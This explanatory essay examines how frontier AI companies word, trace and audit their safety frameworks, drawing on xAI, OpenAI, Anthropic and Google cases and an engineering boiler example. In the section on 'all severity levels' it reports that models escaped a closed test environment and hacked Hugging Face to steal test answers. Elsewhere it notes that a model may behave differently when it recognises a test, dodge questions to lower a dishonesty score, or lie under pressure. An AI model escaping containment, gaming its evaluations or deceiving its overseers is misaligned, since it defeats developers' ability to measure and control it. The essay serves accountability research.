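A simple program can catch vague words. NASA engineers built one in the 1990s that counted weak phrases such as "as appropriate", optional verbs such as "may", and placeholders such as "TBD". These checkers are easy to run, but they raise false alarms. For example, they flag "may" even in a sentence meant to grant permission. They also miss ambiguity that doesn't depend on a particular word. A language model could also look for different readings of a clause, much as Xie and colleagues used one to look for conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec.

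### Rewriting one sentence

xAI (2025) provides a good sentence to practise on, in the *Risk Management Framework* it published that August. If xAI determines that leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event", it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has a more targeted response.

A word checker would flag "may" and, if its list is thorough, "materially" and "unjustifiably". A person would also notice that the sentence has no deadline, and that nothing happens unless xAI "determines" something, which the sentence doesn't require it to do. The version below uses the EARS patterns. The risk owner role comes from xAI's framework, as does the definition of a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which xAI applies there to malicious use. The other figures are invented.

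- **X1.** When anyone reports that a model may be contributing to a catastrophe, the risk owner shall record within 6 hours an estimate of the probability that leaving it running will cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- **X2.** If the estimate exceeds 1 in 10,000, then xAI shall suspend the model within 1 hour.
- **X3.** While the latest estimate exceeds 1 in 10,000, xAI shall keep the model suspended.

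An auditor could check X2 and X3 from time-stamped records. X1 is weaker, because the auditor can confirm that an estimate exists but not that it is right. A risk owner who wanted to keep the model running could write "1 in 20,000". But that number would be on file under the risk owner's name, and others could later compare it with what happened.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

A December 2025 study by SaferAI examined how common such wording is. SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria it derived from the risk management scheme of Campos and colleagues. A framework gets one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". SaferAI weighted the criteria by importance within four areas, and each area counts for a quarter of the total.

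Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the highest-scoring practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The study calls this score the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
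| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

No company scored 25% or more for defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. OpenAI gives figures for severe harm but no probability, so it scored only 10% on the criterion that requires both. No company had a documented process for choosing its tolerance.

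Discretionary wording was most common for major actions like pausing development, where most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". It is often unclear who makes the final decision. No company scored above 50% for its commitment to stop if safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less. The study also reports that no company sets a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. xAI's framework looks like a partial exception, because it requires models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 questions from an internal set of restricted biology and chemistry queries.

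These scores measure only what the documents say, so a company with careful staff and a short framework would score badly, and one that changed every "may" to "will" could improve its score without changing what it does. The researchers say they check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good, so a company can earn credit for a threshold that is far too high. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, which lets readers challenge individual judgments, but small differences, such as the one between Meta's 21% and Google's 20%, still mean little. Another assessment, by AI Lab Watch, gave Google 20% and Meta 5% because it also considered things such as published research.

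SaferAI also has a stake in the results. The study shares three authors with the scheme behind its criteria. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, and the study discloses that work. Several companies' scores are out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, OpenAI added its second framework in May, and xAI replaced its framework in June.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

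OpenAI came second in SaferAI's ranking, yet a clause in its Preparedness Framework caused a dispute within days of first being applied. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework lists each threshold in a table, with the risk in one column and the safeguards in the next. For High in cybersecurity, it requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning protections against a model that works against its developer's intentions while the company's own staff are using it.

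The column on risk contains the only reason for this requirement. A model that could get around OpenAI's monitoring, or out of the closed environments in which it runs, could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But that passage begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack, for example, without human direction. The table therefore has two readings:

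```
Strict reading:
   High in cybersecurity
   AND large-scale internal use
   → misalignment safeguards required

Autonomy reading:
   High in cybersecurity
   AND large-scale internal use
   AND long-range autonomy
   → misalignment safeguards required
```

The table's layout favors the strict reading. Entries in the safeguards column have their own conditions, such as "for external deployment", so a reader would expect any condition about autonomy to be there too. Tracing the safeguard back to its reason favors the autonomy reading. If the safeguard applied to a model that can't act alone for long, it would be an orphan requirement, with no reason to trace back to. A tool that checks for ambiguous words would miss this problem, because the ambiguity comes from splitting a requirement and its reason between two columns.

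In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls its own wording ambiguous, says it had always meant the autonomy reading, and says it will make this more explicit in future versions. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later complained about the missing risk tiers, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's view that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

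Whether OpenAI complied probably depends on the reading. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. It therefore very likely fell short on the strict reading, but it complied on the autonomy reading if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

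### A condition nobody could measure

OpenAI could not show this directly. It writes in the system card that it does "not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relies on substitutes, such as a test of command-line work. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

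The other evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, run by the security company Irregular. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for working alone.

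OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently for the two conditions. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it "cannot rule out the possibility". For autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

| What OpenAI knows about autonomy | Strict reading | Autonomy reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has it | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
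| The model lacks it | Safeguards required | Not required |
| Nobody can tell | Safeguards required | The framework gives no answer |

OpenAI's clarification settles which reading it meant but leaves the last row unresolved. A better clause would state the default: "While OpenAI has not ruled out long-range autonomy in a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI shall apply misalignment safeguards to its large-scale internal use." OpenAI could reasonably prefer the opposite default, but readers would still know which one it had chosen.

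### "All severity levels"

By July, both readings led to the same conclusion about OpenAI's newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said this was clearly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

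The breach also exposed a second unclear clause. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that several safety experts thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI has promised to halt development. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It finds and exploits previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
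- It devises and carries out "novel strategies" for attacks on "hardened targets", given only a general goal.

Johnston thought the models were Critical on a plain reading, but conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" was open to dispute. OpenAI could argue, for example, that a model must also find flaws that give control of a computer's operating system. That argument would apply only to the first test, since the second doesn't mention severity. The second depends on whether the attack was novel and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, and OpenAI defines neither term. The company did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models were Critical.

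When OpenAI concluded in August that Astra might be Critical, it paused only part of its work on the model. Whether this counts as halting development depends on another loosely worded clause. OpenAI promised to halt "until we have specified" safeguards for Critical models, and a company can specify a safeguard without building it. OpenAI did more than those words require, because it made each paused task meet stricter security rules before restarting it, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

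### A precise limit that did not hold

xAI's 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, from its August 2025 framework, is the sort of number that OpenAI's critics wanted. MASK asks a model the same thing twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to lie. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

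xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives several explanations for releasing that model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI suggests that its safety training may be partly responsible, because it teaches the model to answer everything that isn't clearly malicious. The company isn't seriously concerned, because it doesn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. xAI also says that the model is worse than Grok 4 at tasks that could help with weapons or hacking, and so presents a low risk overall. It doesn't mention the 50% limit. Elsewhere in the same document, xAI notes that people can use the model for general chat.

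The limit has no exception for coding models, but xAI could have relied on a passage at the end of the framework, where it writes that for some types of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Because of that passage, an outsider can't be certain that even a score of 71.9% broke the framework. A trace of a numerical limit therefore needs to include every clause that could override it.

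The limit was also imprecise, because xAI's framework doesn't specify whether it applies to a model's answers with or without reasoning. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in the company's catalogue of AI models, gives another xAI model a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. That model would be within the limit only when it reasons.

Even a dishonesty rate well below 50% would provide little evidence about loss of control, the risk that the limit was meant to address. MASK measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, not whether it pursues goals of its own. A model with such goals might answer honestly to avoid suspicion. xAI partly concedes this in its framework, where it says that a system may change its behavior if it can recognize a test. A model can also lower its rate by dodging questions, because only an explicit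 contradiction counts. In Zave and Jackson's terms, xAI wrote a precise specification without arguing that it would achieve the requirement.

xAI didn't fix or remove the limit straight away. In December, xAI (2025) repeated it, along with the limit of 1 in 20 on restricted queries, in a new framework written to comply with SB 53. Both were gone by the end of June, when xAI (2026) published a version with no numerical risk threshold at all. xAI now promises that it "will only proceed" with a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The verb is much firmer than "may", but xAI doesn't define "acceptable". The sentence about shutting down a system is still there, except that the trigger is now a greater likelihood of "a risk" instead of a catastrophic event.

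The June framework also refers to risk tiers that it never defines. xAI writes that before accepting a risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". The full sentence is identical to one that OpenAI published a month earlier in its Frontier Governance Framework, which then gives tiers for three of the four categories. xAI may define its tiers in an unpublished document, such as the copy of its framework that it must give the EU's AI Office. Readers of the public version cannot tell which tier a Grok model is in, or whether xAI has any tiers.

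### The case for flexible wording

xAI's experience supports an argument that developers often make, that it is too early for precise commitments. A number written today may measure the wrong thing, as the MASK limit did, or something nobody can measure, like the safety buffer that Anthropic abandoned. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* makes a similar criticism of a proposed blueprint for US rules, whose most important requirements depend on evaluation methods and measures of loss of control that don't yet exist. SaferAI's researchers also accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain.

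SB 53 gives developers a less respectable reason to be vague. A company that publishes a limit of 50% and releases a model at 71.9% risks a penalty, but it is very hard to show that a company has broken a promise of "acceptable" risk. xAI dropped its numbers six months after the law took effect. It may have decided that MASK was a poor measure, which would have been a good reason, but it gave no explanation in the new framework.

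Immature science explains some of the vagueness, but not all of it. A company does not need a better theory of AI to write down who can stop a release or how often it will test its models. If uncertainty were the main obstacle, companies should score much higher on governance than on risk analysis, but the medians in SaferAI's study were 20% and 17%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, a practice that other industries have used for decades. The governance ceiling of 75% shows that some companies have already made firm commitments of this kind. Anthropic, for example, scored 100% for specifying how often it would evaluate its models, both in months and in added computing power.

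Developers can also commit to a number they aren't sure about if they label it provisional. xAI could have kept the 50% limit with a review date, a named person who could grant exceptions, and a promise to publish the reason for each exception. Grok Code Fast 1 might still have scored 71.9%, but readers would have known who had allowed it and why.

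## Keeping links valid when models and frameworks change

When xAI removed its 50% limit on lying, any MASK score filed under that limit no longer had a requirement to check. Smaller edits are harder to spot because the link stays in place while the wording or the model at one end changes. Engineers manage this through *change control*, a set of rules for proposing, reviewing and recording changes. It starts from a *baseline*, a set of versioned items that nobody may alter without approval.

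### One change to the boiler

The boiler's makers have learned that the brick lining raises the pressure by 2.8 bar after the fuel stops, so they want to lower the cut-off point in R1 from 8 bar to 6. Before editing anything, they do an *impact analysis*, following the trace links from R1 in both directions to see what else the change could affect.

Each link includes the version numbers of its two ends from the last time somebody checked it. Once R1 moves from version 1 to version 2, the numbers no longer match on any link that touches R1, and the program marks those links as *suspect*. A suspect link may still be correct, but somebody has to check. R1 has three links:

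| Suspect link | What to check | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| G1 → R1 | Does a cut-off at 6 bar keep the pressure below 10? | Yes: 6 + 0.2 + 2.8 = 9 bar |
| R1 → R5 | Can the controller still wait for a 7.8 bar reading? | No, R5 must change to 5.8 bar |
| R1 → T1 | Does raising the pressure to 8 bar still test R1? | No, the technician must time the valves from 6 bar |

Changing R5 makes its link to T5 suspect in turn, so the makers rewrite that test too. The flagging stops there. The link between the hazard and the safety goal is not suspect, because neither has changed. If flags spread automatically from link to link, one edit could mark most of the file, and engineers would soon start clearing flags without reading them.

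IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis for software modifications. If a change affects safety, developers must return to an appropriate earlier phase, in this case the software safety requirements, and redo the phases that follow. At SIL 3, the boiler's level, the standard highly recommends reverifying the changed modules and any others the change affects, and either revalidating the complete system or rerunning selected validation tests. The earlier passing results for T1 and T5 stay on file as evidence about the old baseline only.

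An impact analysis can find only the effects that the links lead to. If the laundry's presses need steam at 6.5 bar and nobody recorded that, the new cut-off will trip every morning even though T1 and T5 both pass. Revalidating the whole boiler in normal use would reveal the problem.

### When an old evaluation can stand for a new model

Further training can change any of a model's weights. Since no links connect individual weights to requirements, engineers can't tell which evaluation results the training affected, so strictly speaking every result becomes suspect. The developer has to rerun the evaluations or argue that the old results still hold.

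Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made such an argument for a smaller model. As Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* explains, Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of Google's capability thresholds, and Flash is less capable than Pro, so Google relied on Pro's results. This is reasonable, but it works in only one direction:

| Finding about the tested model | Holds for a less capable version? | Holds for a more capable version? |
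|---|---|---|
| Below a capability threshold | Probably | Not without new tests |
| Above a capability threshold | Not without new tests | Probably |
| Refuses dangerous requests | Not without new tests | Not without new tests |

"Less capable" also has to mean weaker at the dangerous task. A small model could score lower overall and still be better at finding software flaws if its developer trained it heavily on code.

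Current rules on when to test or report again mostly rely on judgment:

| Rule | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy from October 2024 | Four times the "effective compute", or six months of accumulated improvements after training |
| Anthropic's policy from July 2026 | Releasing a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analyzed |
| Google's framework | "Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" |
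| SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model |

Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method, so the 2024 rule gave Anthropic's staff a number to check. The current rule, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), depends on what counts as "significantly". But it has the advantage of comparing a new model with those Anthropic has already analyzed, not just the previous release. Five updates that each add 4 points to a test score might each look minor, but together they add 20 points. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not a new model triggers an analysis.

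A safeguard can fail without anyone editing a document, and traceability software then won't flag its links. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised an earlier rating of its chemical and biological risk after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous content, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Developers need scheduled retests to catch such failures.

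Documents that refer to older documents cause a related problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card for more about known limitations, and that card refers them to the 3.5 Flash card. In both the 3.7 and 3.6 cards, Google writes that it has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety", so a reader can't tell whether it did so once or twice.

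### The Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for solving complex problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, which described the exchange in Model Republic, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google said it had also run further safety evaluations and that the results supported the launch.

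Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days after the Deep Think update, and Google gave it a separate model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, people had used an unannounced model for a week while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluations.

Google DeepMind's documents don't settle the matter. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model, which fits Google's account. But Google had published a separate card for the previous generation, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), so it had not always treated the mode as just a setting. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls 3.1 Pro the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series, which is compatible with either account. Google DeepMind published the risk evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier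 Safety Framework Report* (2025), three months before the update.

I think the argument over which weights Deep Think used matters less than it seems, because Google's trigger is a material increase in performance, which can happen with or without new weights. The rise from 31% to 85% on ARC-AGI-2 would be hard to call immaterial, even though some of it probably came from comparing Deep Think with the ordinary mode, and the benchmark doesn't measure a dangerous ability. Google also couldn't reuse the argument it made for Flash, because this time the untested version was the more capable one.

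Google may well have kept its promise if it ran the additional evaluations it mentioned, because the wording that Model Republic quotes commits it to running evaluations but not to publishing them. To check this, however, outsiders need a public link between the February version and the evaluation results, which Google's replies to the Midas Project didn't provide.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

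When a developer changes its framework, the links at the top of the chain become suspect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised in the first version to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

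Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed most of the structure:

| Earlier commitment | In version 3.0 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | A recommendation for the whole industry, with delays promised only in certain competitive situations | Dropped as a general commitment |
| Lists of required controls for future safety levels | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, also as a recommendation | Replaced |
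| Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Replaced |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments" | Moved |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic will match their level of protection. Both conditions would be difficult to establish in a close race.

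Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic also says its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Anthropic also feared that it couldn't meet its highest security requirements alone. It could have defined them to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

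Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, gives another reason. Model Republic quotes him saying the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. The concern is still serious, because a strict rule about safeguards does little good if it distorts the capability measurements that trigger it.

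Critics mostly accept that Anthropic was open about the change but object to the change itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thanks the company for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, then argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them will make future coordination harder. In a second post with the same title, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That is a little too strong, since Anthropic does commit to publishing Risk Reports and maintaining its existing protections. But it is accurate about the most important promise, because Anthropic can now go ahead with a model that falls short of its own recommendations. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit, but it didn't restore the commitment.

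### A threshold with several wordings

Later versions also changed the threshold for automated AI research, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI development. In version 3.0, a model reached this threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.4, effective 8 July, excluded cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

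Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change, but the threshold's wording matters a great deal when the evidence is close to the line. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the latest revision. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. A record that the threshold was not met is therefore incomplete unless it identifies the version of the threshold.

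On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. However, he found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone tracing the threshold from the policy page would have missed that Anthropic considered it met.

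### Two documents for one company

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. For its legal duties under SB 53, the company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published shortly before the law took effect. Model Republic describes this framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI also has two frameworks, but the consequence of the split is clearer in Anthropic's case, because the company could drop its general commitment on safeguards from the voluntary policy without changing the document that is enforceable under SB 53.

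SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the Frontier Compliance Framework is Anthropic's framework for this purpose, the duty to justify changes doesn't cover Anthropic's more detailed voluntary policy, where most of the changes happen. The two documents also have different safety goals. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example, while Anthropic's compliance documents use SB 53's numerical definition. A finding that the risk is low under one definition doesn't automatically apply under the other.

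There is a reasonable case for having two documents, because companies would probably promise less if every sentence in a voluntary policy could lead to a fine. But Anthropic could publish a table that links each duty in the compliance framework to the part of the voluntary policy that implements it. A change to the policy would make those links suspect, and somebody would have to check whether the company still met its legal duties.

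### Telling correction from retreat

SaferAI found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. Its researchers argue that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless companies publish change logs that give reasons for the changes.

Anthropic publishes more of this history than most companies need to, which makes it possible to see what a good log requires:

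| Change | Reason given | What a reader would still want |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: testing interval extended from three months to six | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | Little, since Anthropic disclosed that it had missed the old deadline by three days |
| May 2025: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users is the larger threat | Whether Anthropic could have met the old standard, which it had to apply that month |
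| February 2026: version 3.0 | A link to a post | A list of every dropped commitment |
| July 2026: 90-day deadline for publishing a new constitution runs from a model's deployment, not from the internal update | "We clarified the language" | Why the clock should start later |

Anthropic promises to record the differences between versions in its change log. Version 3.0 made the largest change, but its entry is one of the shortest, with two sentences and a link to a post. The post explains the company's reasoning at length but does not mention pausing. Anthropic offers a *redline*, a copy with every insertion and deletion marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but lists none for 3.0.

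A useful entry would give the old and new wording, the reason for the change, who approved it, and which earlier findings need review. It would also state what the old wording would have required of the company's current models. This last item would do the most to reveal a weakened commitment, because a company that relaxed a rule just before breaking it would have to say so in the entry.

Loosening a requirement doesn't always make a system unsafe. Suppose the boiler's new valves fail their test because they take too long to close, and the makers relax R1 from 2 seconds to 3. The pressure would then peak at 6 + 0.3 + 2.8 = 9.1 bar, still below 10. If the log included the failed test and this calculation, a reader could see that the makers had loosened R1 because of the failure and that the boiler was still safe.

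Anthropic's log of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), comes closer to this standard. It lists each change with a date and usually a reason, and it keeps the old wording. For instance, when the company moved a security project's deadline from 15 May to 30 September, it explained that it had shifted resources to a broader security effort.

Anthropic seems to have missed a link when, on 19 October, it retired its goal on upholding Claude's constitution. It did so partly because a check of its training data had found nothing beyond what existing reviews were already catching. Further down the same page, the company still lists "systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution" among the goals it expects to have accomplished by the time AI can automate research. A suspect flag on the retired goal would have led someone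 to that sentence.

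## Auditing the chain from goal to evidence

Anyone could notice Anthropic's leftover reference to its retired goal because it was on a public page. But most of the chain behind a safety commitment is in files that only the company can open, so an independent auditor has to read them.

### What an assessor does

IEC 61508 separates two jobs that people often call auditing. In a *functional safety audit*, the auditor checks whether people followed the planned procedures. In a *functional safety assessment*, the assessor uses the evidence to judge whether the system is safe enough. The boiler's makers could pass the audit and fail the assessment, for instance by carefully following a test procedure that never covers a hot restart.

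The assessment covers every phase from the hazard analysis onwards. The makers must complete it before the hazard can arise, which for the boiler means before anyone lights the burner. The standard gives assessors access to everyone who worked on the system and to all relevant information and equipment. At the end, the assessors recommend acceptance, acceptance with conditions, or rejection.

The assessor's required independence rises with the SIL:

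| SIL | A person outside the work | A separate department | A separate organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough | More than required | More than required |
| 2 | Enough for familiar designs | Better for new or complex designs | More than required |
| 3 | Not enough | Enough for familiar designs | Better for new or complex designs |
| 4 | Not enough | Not enough | Required |

The boiler's cut-off is SIL 3, so a colleague in the same department can't assess it. A small firm with only one department would have to hire an outside assessor. For the hazard analysis, which is done before any SIL is assigned, the standard bases the required independence on how severe the accident could be.

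### Following a thread

A program can find missing links in a trace matrix, so assessors spend their time on checks that need human judgment. They usually pick a hazard and trace it through to the evidence. For the boiler, an assessor would start from excessive pressure, go through the safety goal to R1, and ask for the record of T1. Suppose the record gives a closing time of 1.6 seconds. The assessor would check which controller and valves the technician tested, when the pressure gauge was last calibrated, and at what pressure timing started. If timing started at 8 bar, the test dates from before the makers lowered the cut-off to 6 bar, and the current version of R1 has no test result. The assessor might also ask to see the test repeated.

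Then the assessor picks a test and works up, which is how T4 would expose the orphan R4.

The FAA has traditionally organized its reviews of aircraft software around four stages: planning, development, verification and final certification. In the development review, reviewers trace a sample of requirements down to the code and a sample of code back up to the requirements. In its guidance, the FAA suggests holding this review when about half of the development data is ready, so that reviewers have something to examine and developers can still correct bad habits before producing the rest. The FAA authorizes other people to do much of this work on its behalf, and some of them are the manufacturer's own employees, so aviation hasn't fully solved the problem of independence either.

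### What a sample can show

Nobody can follow every thread in a large project, so assessors check a sample. As in the van's trials, the result depends on the share of faults, p, and the number of random checks, n:

chance of finding at least one broken link = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 5% broken and 59 checked, that is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. Rarer faults need far larger samples:

| Share of links broken | Chance that 59 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
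|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

If all 59 sampled links are sound, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the links in the file are broken. In a file of 4,000 links, about 200 could still be broken. If the most important link is the only broken one, a random sample of 59 has a 1.5% chance of including it. Assessors therefore check every link under the worst hazards and sample the rest.

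The formula also assumes that the assessor recognizes every broken link they check. An assessor who notices only half of them has a 78% chance of finding one in 59 checks, and would need 119 checks to reach 95%. It also matters who draws the sample, because a company that chooses which records to show can leave out the ones with broken links.

Following whole threads from goal to evidence takes about as many checks as sampling scattered links. If 5% of links are broken, the breaks are independent, and each thread has five links, following 12 threads (60 checks) gives a 95% chance of finding at least one break. Assessors can also see whether the steps in a thread make sense together, which they can't do by checking scattered links.

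### Who could audit an AI developer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these companies use internal auditors, as banks and listed companies already do. The auditors would work for the company but report directly to its board. They could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the way the company makes decisions. Reviews of decision-making are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can become detached from the actual state of the technical systems. For example, Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017, when attackers exploited known flaws that it had failed to patch.

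What auditors can conclude depends on what they can read. Gomez and colleagues use four categories of information, taken from a 2025 paper by Aidan Homewood and colleagues. Applied to OpenAI's virology test of GPT-6 Astra, they would work like this:

| Information | What the auditor would examine | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: policies, organization charts, board minutes | Who may approve a release | Who was responsible |
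| Procedural: methods and system documentation | How OpenAI runs and scores the 322 questions | Whether the test was well designed |
| Operational: interviews and incident records | How staff reached the decision | Whether they followed the procedure |
| Technical: logs, raw results, weights | The run that produced the 56% | Whether the score belongs to the model OpenAI released |

The first row is easy to share, but the last is dangerous to share because it includes the weights. Companies can limit the danger without refusing access. For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, time-limited access to the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. Auditors can also reach a narrow conclusion by reviewing procedures alone. Without using the weights, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether outsiders could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to a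 dangerous level, and recommended changes to the method. When auditors can't get technical evidence, Gomez and colleagues want them to offer only *limited assurance* and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

Gomez and colleagues favor a mixed team, with an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. The chief auditor can read the most sensitive files, and the outsiders make it harder to dismiss the result as a company's assessment of itself. Timing the audits is harder than staffing them. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit could be three models behind. They suggest keeping the yearly cycle for governance, checking the fastest-moving risks more often, and responding to incidents with quick reviews that take six to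 eight weeks.

Homewood and colleagues propose a *third-party compliance review*, in which an outside body checks whether a company is following its safety framework. They describe versions from minimal to comprehensive, with more comprehensive reviews getting more access. A reviewer with access to policies and a few interviews could confirm that the company has the committees it promised, and one with logs and test records could confirm that it ran the promised tests on the right model. Neither reviewer would have to judge whether the framework is adequate.

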